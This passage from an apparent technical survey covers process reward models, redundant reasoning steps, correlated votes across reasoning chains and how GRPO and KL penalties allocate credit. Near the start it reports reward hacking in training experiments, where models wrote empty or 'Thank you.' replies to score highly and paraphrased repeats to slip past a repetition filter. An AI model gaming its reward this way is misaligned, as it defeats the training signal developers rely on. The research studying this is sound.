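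With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3 per cent using only the PRM, compared with 48.3 using only a rule-based checker. Using the PRM on every problem and the checker on a tenth of them gave 53.3. Most of the advantage from combining them came from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four, the average was 46.0 per cent with both and 45.3 with the checker alone. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on those four benchmarks was larger: 44.5 per cent with both and 41.0 with the checker alone.

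Taking the minimum over the steps delayed exploitation of the PRM but did not end it. When the PRM was the only reward, the model eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The PRM scored these highly because its input is only the text up to the current step, which does not show whether a solution will follow. The minimum also cannot penalise a chain for missing steps.

Cheng and colleagues saw another failure, this one directly involving repetition, when they doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the checker because their final answers were right, and training collapsed within five updates.

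Cheng and colleagues used a program to detect repeated strings of text and gave solutions that contained them no reward for a correct answer. This did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. Scoring a chain by its minimum step score did not prevent repetition either, because repeating a good step leaves the minimum unchanged.

### Can PRMs recognise a redundant step?

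The minimum, the product and Clip would all penalise repetition if the PRM gave repeated steps low scores. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether PRMs can recognise such steps. It has more than 6,000 problems with about 80,000 labelled steps, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), one category tests whether a PRM can identify redundant steps, and another tests whether it can detect circular reasoning, in which an argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

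The benchmark's main score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising good steps and one for recognising flawed ones. A PRM that accepted every step would score below 50, because its F1 on flawed steps would be zero. The first five rows below come from the PRMBench leaderboard as of September 2025. The last two come from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

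| Scorer | Overall | Redundancy | Circularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (general model) | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 |
| o1-mini (general model) | 68.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 66.8 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 60.0 | 61.0 | 50.1 |
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 47.0 | 44.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 49.1 | 55.0 |
| The same PRM after retraining | 68.0 | 53.5 | 66.0 |

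Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B comes close to GPT-4o overall but is barely better at detecting redundancy than a program that accepts everything. A newer PRM in *MedPRMBench* (2026) also has its lowest scores on redundancy (52.8) and circularity (55.6). The general models in the table date from 2024, so current ones may do considerably better. The leaderboard gives Skywork-PRM-7B an overall score of 36.2, while Cheng and colleagues list 65.1, so small differences between sources mean little.

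Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM on pairs of right and wrong next steps for the same partial solution, teaching it to score the right one higher. Many of the wrong steps were later steps from the same solution, presented too early. The share of flawed steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69 to 47 per cent, while the share of good steps it rejected rose from 4 to 13 per cent. The PRM improved much less on redundancy than on circularity. Some of both gains may reflect a stricter PRM, since the training did not specifically use repeated steps as wrong continuations.

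A low redundancy score is not necessarily a fault, because a PRM that judges only correctness should accept a true statement even when it is repeated. If the PRM gave a harmless restatement 0.2, taking the minimum step score would mean rejecting an otherwise perfect proof. Developers who want to discourage repetition might do better to score redundancy separately from correctness.

### Using a solver to reward new deductions

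*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles. Its method, SPRING, requires the language model to write each step both in words and as a formal statement. A constraint solver then checks each formal statement against the puzzle's clues, its general rules (such as one person per house) and the earlier steps.

A step is valid if it must be true given the rules and clues. The test for novelty leaves out the clues, because no valid step would count as new if they were included. The solver looks for an arrangement that obeys the general rules and the accepted earlier steps but makes the new statement false. If it finds none, the statement adds no new information. A step also earns no novelty credit if it is equivalent to a clue or follows from the general rules alone.

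Ali and colleagues use three houses and three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, in one of their examples. The clues are that Bob's house serves tea, house 2 serves tea, and Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat's owner.

| Step | Novel? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in house 2 | Yes | The general rules alone would allow him to live elsewhere |
| House 2 is Bob's | No | The first step already says so |
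| Alice does not live in house 3 | Yes | The earlier steps would allow it |
| Alice lives in house 1 | No | It is the only house left for her |
| Bob owns the cat | Yes | The earlier steps say nothing about pets |

The second row shows that the method catches a restatement however the model words it, provided the formal translation is right. The drawback, shown in the fourth row, is that the definition gives no credit for combining earlier steps, even though a person solving the puzzle would consider placing Alice in house 1 to be progress.

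The same definition would fail on the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, because logical equivalence is again too coarse. If the general rules include ordinary arithmetic, the solver would classify the whole solution as a restatement of the problem. The method suits puzzles with many separate clues better than it suits algebra.

When the solver can use the model's version of the clues, the reward is

0.60a + 0.15p + 0.10f + (0.5 + 0.5a) × (0.40n + 0.30c − 0.15d).

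Here a is the accuracy of the answer, p and f reward output that the program can read and that is in the required format, n measures novelty, c measures consistency between the steps and the answer, and d measures contradictions. Repeating a step never raises n: it lowers n if n is the share of steps that are novel, and leaves n unchanged if n is a count of novel steps.

Ali and colleagues trained each model with and without the novelty term to isolate its effect. The table gives the share of 700 ZebraLogic puzzles that each model solved completely. The first column of results shows the better of two versions trained without solver feedback on the steps.

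| Model | No solver feedback | Solver feedback without novelty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

The novelty term helped every model and also helped on two other sets of logic problems. Without it, three of the four models did worse on ZebraLogic than with no solver feedback. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's correct solutions averaged 22 steps with the term and 35 without it, although the full method also solved more of the hard puzzles.

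Some of the extra steps were mistakes rather than repeats. In one puzzle that only the fully trained model solved, the model trained without the novelty term wrote 40 steps that the solver could read. Of these, 22 were valid and 18 contradicted the clues or earlier steps. The fully trained model needed only 11 valid steps, so the other model probably repeated some deductions.

### When repetition helps

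Repeating an intermediate result just before using it may make a copying error less likely, and rechecking can reveal a mistake, such as the wrong sign in (−5 ± 1)/2. Cheng and colleagues note that backtracking and verification can improve reasoning, even though a model may learn them because they earn high scores. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with a moderate penalty, solutions grew longer as accuracy rose.

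The table shows how each rule handles a recheck that scores 0.9 when the original error scored 0.2 and is still in the text.

| Rule | Recheck confirms a correct result | Recheck corrects an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Adds 0.9 | Adds 0.9 |
| Mean | Rises if it was below 0.9 | Rises, but the error still counts |
| Minimum, including PURE | No change | No change, because the error stays the lowest step |
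| Product | Falls by 10% | Falls by 10% |
| Clip, with η = 0.8 | No change | No change, and the penalty for the error stays |
| Delta | Total unchanged, but the recheck gets credit for its own score | The same |
| Solver-based novelty | No credit | Credit, if the corrected statement is new |

The solver can reward a correction because it excludes contradictory steps from those it accepts. Of the other rules, the minimum especially penalizes models that find their own mistakes. A chain that makes an error and fixes it scores the same as one that leaves the error unfixed, and lower than one that avoids difficult steps.

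A reward for the final answer can make up for this. With the weights in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a recheck that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 5 points, far more than any single step can. This is a reason to reward useful repetition only through the answer and give repeated steps no reward of their own. But the reward for a correct answer also applies to every pointless repeat in the same chain, and the repetitive solutions that ended Cheng and colleagues' training run had correct answers.

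## Are repeated chains independent evidence for an answer?

Every copy of a chain helps to estimate which answer the language model is most likely to give. But a copy adds evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that it could have gone wrong independently of the others.

### Adding up the ways to reach an answer

The probability that a model gives answer a to problem x is the sum of the probabilities of all chains that end in a:

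P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x), over every chain c that ends in a.

As in the earlier parsing example, suppose the argument for the right answer has three wordings with probability 0.2 each, and the argument for a wrong answer has one wording with probability 0.4. The wrong answer wins if we keep the probability of only one wording per argument, and the two answers tie if each argument gets one vote.

*Data-Oriented Language Processing* (Bod and Scha, 1996) describes a sentence parser that cuts stored sentence trees into fragments of every size and joins fragments to build trees for new sentences. It can build the same tree from a few large fragments or many small ones. In the paper's example, three ways of building the tree for "Mary likes Susan" have probabilities of 1/160, 1/320 and 1/1280, so the most probable one accounts for only 8/13 of their total.

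They trained the parser on 500 trees and tested it on 100 sentences. It got 64 per cent of the trees exactly right when it chose the tree with the largest total probability, compared with 46 per cent when it chose the tree built by the single most probable derivation.

No efficient method is known for finding the tree with the largest total exactly, so the parser sampled 100 random derivations and chose the tree that came up most often. Majority voting over reasoning chains works the same way. The standard error of a tree's share of the sample is at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for 100 samples. For a vote over eight chains, it could be as high as 0.18, and discarding copies would make the estimate even worse.

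But choosing the most probable derivation sometimes works well. Bod and Scha also report a result by Khalil Sima'an, who used only fragments with at most two open slots for other fragments. In his test, this choice did practically as well as choosing the tree with the largest total probability. This is probably because fewer fragments leave fewer ways to build each tree. Cohen and colleagues note that the shortcut works when most of a tree's probability lies in one derivation. Reasoning chains rarely meet this condition, because a model can word an argument in so many ways that each exact text has a tiny probability.

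A vote over chains can count each one equally or weight it by its probability. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the two methods on the Qwen3 models and found that probability-weighted votes often did worse than plain majority votes under ordinary low-temperature sampling. One explanation it offers is that, among chains for the same problem, the more probable ones are less accurate about as often as they are more accurate.

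Another possible reason is that sampling already draws probable chains more often, so weighting them by probability counts the probability twice. In the example with three wordings, the average weight per draw is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for the right answer and 0.4² = 0.16 for the wrong one. The weighted vote therefore tends to pick the wrong answer, although the right one is more probable.

### Frequent answers and shared errors

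A larger sample gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges on the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain has a 40 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote is then right 32 per cent of the time with five chains and only 15 per cent of the time with 25.

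A strong model's errors may recur in almost every chain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested 2025 models on the American law school admission test. On one official test of 77 questions, voting over five samples left the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 unchanged, and the few errors of the leading models recurred in all five samples. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong, so some of its errors varied between samples.

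Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from the same model coincide. If n sampled answers to a problem are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the measure is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

C is the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. The three sign-error chains in the running example all end in −2 and −3, so C = 1. If one of them had ended in a different answer, C would be 1/3.

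The experiment used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without first writing a long chain of reasoning, so it compared the two modes using the same weights. The table shows the average chance that two wrong answers are the same, with eight samples per problem.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51% | 38% | 49% | 30% |
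| AIME | 26% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| AMC | 25% | 22% | 59% | 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77% | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 60% | 77% | 59% |

GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, so random wrong answers would coincide a third of the time. The other high figures are harder to explain by chance, because MMLU-Pro has ten options and the three mathematics benchmarks have open answers. In every row, wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on than with it off. Althoubi also compared only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the difference remained in all nine comparisons with enough such problems.

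Reasoning also made the model wrong less often. Without reasoning, fewer than half of the samples were correct on an average of 37 per cent of problems. With reasoning, that fell to 14 per cent. These effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight chains removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

The measure compares answers, so it does not show that the chains contained the same argument. This makes little difference to a vote, because votes for the same wrong answer add up whether or not the chains reached it by the same argument.

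### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey sampling expresses how much correlated votes are worth. Let Yᵢ be 1 if chain i is correct and 0 if not, let s be the average accuracy, and let ρ be the correlation between any two chains' correctness. Each Yᵢ has variance s(1 − s), and each pair has covariance ρs(1 − s). The sum of n votes therefore has variance

ns(1 − s) + n(n − 1)ρs(1 − s).

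Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, which is s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent votes has variance s(1 − s)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five chains with ρ = 0.9 are worth 5/4.6, or about 1.1 independent votes. Adding more chains cannot raise m above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1 here. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten votes.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured this correlation for chains from a single model. On GSM8K, 32 chains reached 96 to 98 per cent of the ceiling for three model families. By the formula, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and a ceiling of about two votes. Varying the prompt template lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 model-benchmark combinations, by an average of 16 per cent. The gain is modest, since a fall from 0.50 to 0.42 raises the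 ceiling only from 2.0 to 2.4 votes.

The correlation arises because some problems are easier for the model than others, not because one chain influences another. Repeated runs on the same prompt are independent draws. If θ is the model's chance of success on a problem, then ρ is the variance of θ across problems divided by s(1 − s). Bay and Yearick report that dependence within a problem is close to zero, and that differences in difficulty account for the rest of the correlation.

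For this reason, they apply the formula to estimating a model's accuracy and not to choosing an answer. Two invented models show the difference, on questions with two possible answers:

| Model | Chance of success on each problem | Average accuracy | ρ | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on half, 0.65 on the other half | 80% | 0.14 | 100% |
| B | 0.40 on 12.3%, 0.856 on the rest | 80% | 0.14 | 88% |

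Both models have a ceiling of about seven effective votes, but a large enough vote gets every problem right for model A, because the right answer is always the more common one. For model B, a large vote fails on every problem in the difficult group. The result depends on how often θ falls below one half.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes the same point with voters who do copy. With probability χ, they all repeat one common signal, and otherwise they vote independently, so the correlation between their votes is χ. Suppose χ is 0.2 and each voter is right 70 per cent of the time. The ceiling is then five effective votes, and five independent voters would be right 84 per cent of the time. But a very large group is right 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 94 per cent of the time, because its members copy the common signal only a fifth of the time.

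*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to verifiers, in this case nine language models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The two effective votes in the title imply an average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. Different models can therefore share errors too, perhaps because the same items are ambiguous for all of them.

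The correlation between repeated verdicts from one verifier must be calculated separately for correct and incorrect solutions, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones, with independent errors each time. Over all solutions, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.64, which would suggest that five verdicts are worth only 1.4 independent ones. Yet a majority of the five is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one verdict. The verdicts agree mostly because they are right, and the correlation is zero when calculated separately for correct and incorrect solutions.

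### When counting once helps and when it hurts

A weighted vote can pick the wrong answer when it counts copies of the same mistake separately. For example, five chains might repeat one flawed argument in different words and score 0.6 each, while three chains each reach the right answer by a different argument and score 0.8 each. The wrong answer wins by 3.0 to 2.4, but it would lose by 2.4 to 0.6 if each equivalence class counted once.

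The same correction is harmful in other cases. Suppose a problem has one standard method and needs a long calculation. Seven chains use that method and reach the right answer, each scored 0.7. Two other chains make different mistakes that lead to the same wrong answer, each scored 0.6. The plain weighted vote picks the right answer by 4.9 to 1.2. If each class of equivalent chains counts only once, the wrong answer wins by 1.2 to 0.7. The seven chains share a method, but each could have made a separate arithmetic mistake, so their agreement is evidence for the answer.

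A discount can fall between these extremes. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes multiplying the evidence from each of n sources with a shared origin by 1/(1 + ρ(n − 1)). When ρ is zero, every source counts in full, and as ρ approaches one, the group's combined weight approaches that of a single source. The table applies several rules to both examples and lists the right answer's total first.

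| Rule | Copied mistake | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 2.4 to 3.0 | 4.9 to 1.2 |
| Each class once | 2.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Discount with ρ = 0.3 | 2.4 to 1.4 | 1.8 to 1.2 |
| Mean score | 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Maximum score | 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Sum of log-odds | 4.2 to 2.0 | 5.9 to 0.8 |

Any ρ from about 0.07 to 0.51 gives the right answer in both examples. ρ should be low if the likely error is a slip in one calculation and high if the method itself may be wrong, but a program often cannot determine which applies. Wu describes the discount as a heuristic and did not test it.

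Yu and colleagues provide some theoretical support for it. They ask which weights minimize the expected error when averaging numerical representations of the chains. For equally good chains, equal weights are best exactly when every chain has the same total covariance with the whole sample, including itself. Chains drawn from one prompt meet this condition on average, which favors a plain vote. A sample of five close copies and three unrelated chains does not meet it. If the copies have a correlation of 0.9, each should get 1/4.6, or 0.22, of an unrelated chain's weight, the same factor as in Wu's discount. However, the result applies to averages, and a vote over separate answers can behave differently.

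The last row of the table shows that copying is only part of the problem in the first example. Wu proves that putting a threshold on a weighted total is equivalent to putting one on the probability of being right only if the weights are proportional to the evidence each source provides, measured in log-odds. Suppose a score p is an accurate probability, there are two possible answers and the chains err independently. The proper weight is then log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for a score of 0.6 and 1.39 for a score of 0.8. The five copies total 2.0 and the three better arguments total 4.2, so the better arguments win even without a discount for copying. But this rule still counts every copy, so eleven copies would outweigh the three arguments.

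The mean and the maximum also pick the correct answer in both examples, because neither grows with the number of copies. But one overrated chain can easily make either rule fail. If a single chain reached some other wrong answer and scored 0.95, either rule would select that answer, however many sound chains reached the correct one.

Wu also identifies a fault in rules that accept an answer once its total support passes a fixed threshold. Suppose each source supports a true claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time, and the claim has a prior probability of 20 per cent. If two out of three sources support it, the probability rises to about 39 per cent. If two out of six do, it falls to about 0.1 per cent, because the other four did not support it. A total that counts only supporting sources is the same in both cases. A program that keeps sampling until some answer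 reaches a threshold would have this fault, since even an unlikely answer reaches it eventually.

### Frequency multiplied by mean score

A summed score can always be split into two factors. If nₐ of the n chains reach answer a and their average score is r̄ₐ, the sum is

Σ rᵢ = nₐ × r̄ₐ = n × (nₐ/n) × r̄ₐ.

Since n is the same for every answer, ranking answers by summed score gives the same order as ranking them by frequency times mean score. In the example of the copied mistake, 5/8 × 0.6 = 0.375 exceeds 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.300.

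Combining an answer's frequency with its mean score is reasonable if the score adds information that the frequency lacks, such as whether the algebra is valid. But the two may overlap. A PRM trained on how often chains reach the right answer partly learns which kinds of solution its training model usually gets right. A verifier that takes agreement between answers as an input, like the one Kim and colleagues propose, uses the frequency directly.

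Suppose a wrong answer has a frequency of 0.6 and its reasoning deserves a score of 0.5, while the right answer has a frequency of 0.4 and its reasoning deserves 0.8. If the scorer judges only the reasoning, multiplying frequency by score gives 0.30 for the wrong answer and 0.32 for the right one, so the right answer wins. If the score is instead the average of the deserved score and the frequency, the scores become 0.55 and 0.60, and the products become 0.33 and 0.24. The wrong answer now wins because its frequency is counted twice.

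Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, add an answer's frequency and its average score instead of multiplying them. Their reward-frequency vote scores each chain by its lowest step score and averages these scores for each answer. It then rescales both the averages and the frequencies so that the lowest value among the answers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the two with equal weight. A second method picks the majority answer if at least half of the chains agree on it, and otherwise picks the answer from the highest-scoring chain.

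With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the solver, both methods beat majority voting and best-of-N for every PRM tested on MATH and GSM-Plus. The reward-frequency vote was usually the more reliable of the two. This is probably because frequency and PRM scores fail on different problems. With 128 chains per problem, majority voting was reliable when more than 60 reached the right answer and often failed when fewer than 20 did. The PRM found some of those rare right answers but also rejected some common right answers.

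Adding frequency to PRM scores did not always help. With GPT-4o as the solver on GSM-Plus, majority voting was much worse than best-of-N for two of the three PRMs, and adding frequency brought no further gain.

When a sample contains only two answers, the rescaling also gives one answer 1 and the other 0 on each measure, however small the difference between them. In the example of the copied mistake, the wrong answer gets 1 for frequency and 0 for its mean score, and the right answer gets the reverse. The two answers tie, and they would still tie with fifty copies of the mistake. The rule limits how much an answer can gain from copies, but it also discards the size of the gap in mean score.

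Han and colleagues did not test a plain sum of PRM scores, so their results do not show whether multiplying or adding is better. Althoubi tested weighted votes more broadly, but took the weights from signals in the solver's own output, such as token probabilities and length, rather than from PRM scores. The weighted vote did not do significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 per cent of cases. With only eight chains and similar weights, the number of chains that reach each answer decides almost every vote.

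On many problems, the rule for choosing among the chains' answers cannot affect whether the chosen answer is right. In Han and colleagues' sample from MATH, all 128 chains were right on more than half of the 500 problems, and on about 100 others, none was right.

### Pruning chains before the vote

*DeepPrune* sampled 16 chains per problem from four reasoning models on more than 100 problems and compared every pair. More than 80 per cent of pairs had the same final answer, and for one model, GLM-4.5-Air, the figure was 94.5 per cent. The paper calls such pairs redundant, even if the two chains reach the answer by quite different arguments. EquivPruner instead removes steps that express the same reasoning.

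To save computation, a judge model reads the beginnings of two chains and predicts whether they will end in the same answer. The program groups chains by these predictions, finishes at most 20 from the largest group and takes a majority vote among them. If the judge finds no matches, the program takes the vote over 32 chains instead. The table compares this method with a vote over 512 chains.

| Model and benchmark | Vote over 512 chains | *DeepPrune* | Reduction in tokens |
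|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 66.2% | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 70.7% | 68.7% | 52.5% |

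Each AIME test has 30 problems, so most differences on it are one problem, and the largest is three. Nearly all of the 512 chains were therefore unnecessary for the vote. The grouping was compared with the full vote and with methods that stop chains according to the model's confidence. It wasn't compared with 20 chains chosen at random, which might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that the grouping was useful.

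Another test with Qwen3-32B kept only one chain per group. On AIME 2025, at least one of the kept chains was right on 96.7 per cent of problems when the program merged chains cautiously. This fell to 70 per cent when it merged more freely, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a vote among up to 20 chains from the largest group was right on 90 per cent. The judge had evidently grouped chains with different answers. Keeping some copies protects against such false merges, because a vote can still recover a right answer that a single representative might lose.

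### Counting agreement step by step

*Reasoning Consensus* counts copies at every step, so repetition tends to increase weight rather than being discounted. A stated fact is weighted by the share of chains that contain it. A derived step's weight is the share of chains that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of its premises. If chains derive the same step from different sets of premises, only the best-supported set counts. The answer is weighted the same way.

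Suppose seven of twelve chains reach the right answer, four by one argument and three by another, while the other five repeat a single flawed argument. Each argument consists of one fact, one inference and the answer, and the arguments share no steps. The best-supported route to the right answer gives it a weight of 7/12 × 4/12 × 4/12, or 0.065. The wrong answer gets 5/12 × 5/12 × 5/12, or 0.072. The weighted graph therefore selects the wrong answer, although a majority vote would select the right one, because the seven correct chains are split between two arguments and each fact and inference has less support.

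In the experiments, such losses nearly offset the gains. Over seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, with three chains from each of four models, the method answered 69.4 per cent of questions correctly and majority voting 69.0 per cent. The method was right on 110 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on 91 that the vote got right, while using about four times as many tokens. It helped most on questions that required expert knowledge, where correct chains tend to state the same facts and rules. On those questions, the method corrected the vote 58 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 33 times. It brought no gain on questions about stories, where correct chains shared fewer steps.

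In the same experiments, chains shared 36.9 per cent of their steps when they came from the same model and 28.5 per cent when they came from different models. Majority votes over 12 chains from a single model were right 57.6 to 68.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model, with an average of 64.8. A vote over 12 chains drawn from all four models was right 68.9 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best model on its own, even though two of the others were clearly weaker.

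Chains from different models can still contain the same error. One tax-law question was whether Alice is related to Bob under a rule about a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of the 12 chains treated Alice as the taxpayer and answered no. The other four correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother. The 12 chains came from four models, three each, so the eight wrong chains came from at least three models.

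## What do repeated solutions do to reinforcement learning?

Repeated solutions in reinforcement learning affect which reasoning chains the model becomes more likely to write, so their influence carries over to later problems, whereas in a vote they affect only the answer to the current problem.

### How GRPO divides credit

For each training problem, GRPO samples a group of chains, gives each chain i a reward rᵢ and computes its advantage

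Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training then makes chains with positive advantages more probable and chains with negative advantages less probable. If every chain in the group gets the same reward, σ is zero, the software sets all the advantages to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If a rule-based checker gives a reward of 1 to the five correct chains in the running example and 0 to the three with the sign error, the mean reward μ is 0.625 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.484. Each correct chain has an advantage of 0.375/0.484, or 0.775, and each wrong one has −1.29. The four formula chains receive 3.10 in total and the factoring chain 0.775. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* calls this credit concentration, because an argument's total credit grows in proportion to its number of copies.

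This is not a mistake if the goal is to maximise expected reward, which is the sum of every chain's probability times its reward. Its gradient is

Σ π(c) r(c) ∇log π(c), over every chain c,

where π(c) is the model's probability of writing c. Training cannot add up all possible chains, so it samples some and gives each the same weight. The factor π(c) enters through how often c turns up. Discounting the copies would remove part of that factor, and the result would no longer estimate the gradient of expected reward.

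But maximising expected reward favours solutions that are already common. In a simplified model with one adjustable number, a logit, for each of the three arguments, the gradient for an argument with probability p and reward r is p(r − J), where J is the expected reward. If the probabilities match the sample, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.19 for the correct formula and 0.125 × 0.375 = 0.05 for factoring. If training follows this gradient in small steps until 99 per cent of chains are correct, the ratio of formula to factoring chains rises from 4:1 to about 23:1. Factoring falls from 12.5 to about 4 per cent of chains, although it is always right. The exact figures would differ for a real language model because it uses the same weights for all its chains.

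Losing factoring is harmless on this equation but could hurt on problems where the formula fails. Suppose one method solves 60 out of 100 problems, another solves only 30 of the other 40, and each always works on the problems it can solve. A model that uses only the first method has a pass@k of 60 per cent for every k. A model that uses the second method a fifth of the time has a pass@1 of 54 per cent but a pass@16 of 89 per cent. Pass@k has faults, such as rewarding lucky guesses, but it measures whether the model can still find the less common solution.

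Several experiments have shown this loss of variety. In *ReCo* (2026), for example, GRPO quickly raised the training reward while the sampled chains became more alike.

### A penalty for moving away from the reference model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model π close to a reference model π₀, usually the model before training. The objective becomes

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over chains drawn from π. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation of the optimum. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(c) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives

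π*(c) ∝ π₀(c) × exp(r(c)/β).

If two chains have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between those probabilities does not change. The table applies the formula to the running example, using the sample's shares as the reference probabilities.

| Argument | Reference | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula, correct | 50% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
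| Factoring | 12.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| Quadratic formula with a sign error | 37.5% | 7.5% | 0.003% |

The ratio of formula to factoring stays at 4:1 in every column. The penalty therefore keeps the common argument from displacing the rare one, but it does not remove the common argument's initial advantage. If one argument has ten wordings and another has two, and all twelve have the same reference probability and reward, the first argument ends up with five times the probability of the second. A developer who wants to stay close to the reference model should expect this result. It is double counting only if the goal is to give each argument equal weight.

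When a learned reward model gives graded scores, an argument with many wordings can end up more probable than one with a better score. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of each wording by a factor e² (about 7.4) times larger for an argument that scores 0.9 than for one that scores 0.7. The lower-scoring argument is still more probable after training if its wordings had more than 7.4 times the total reference probability of the other argument's wordings. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that outputs with the same reward keep their reference proportions, so the effect of repeated wordings does not depend on the rewards being only 0 or 1.

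The formula describes an ideal optimum, which training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards that are 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, a model that always writes the same valid output scores as well as one that keeps their full variety. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum becomes the reference model restricted to valid outputs, with their relative proportions unchanged. But a neural network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, and among those it can represent, a small β favors the one that produces valid outputs most often, even if it has lost most of the variety.

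Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, of which the first three are valid. Restricted to those three, the reference model gives them probabilities of 20, 44 and 36 per cent. One candidate policy nearly matches these proportions but produces a valid output only 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent on the third output and produces a valid output 98 per cent of the time. The second policy's expected reward is 0.05 higher and its divergence from the reference model is about 0.78 higher, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β, the weight on the divergence penalty, is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.06. Many experiments with reasoning models use a much smaller β, such as 0.001.

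A larger β protects variety but can lower accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studied planning tasks and found that variety kept falling during training without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A different goal is to sample each outcome with probability proportional to its reward, so that two correct arguments become equally likely, however common each was at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues this by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. A common outcome still appears more often, but each appearance counts for less, so the two effects cancel.

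Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have the same goal for objects that a program builds step by step, such as molecules. If R(x) is the reward of object x and Z is the total reward of all objects, the network should produce x with probability R(x)/Z. One training method, trajectory balance, tries to make every sequence of building steps satisfy

Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of backward probabilities).

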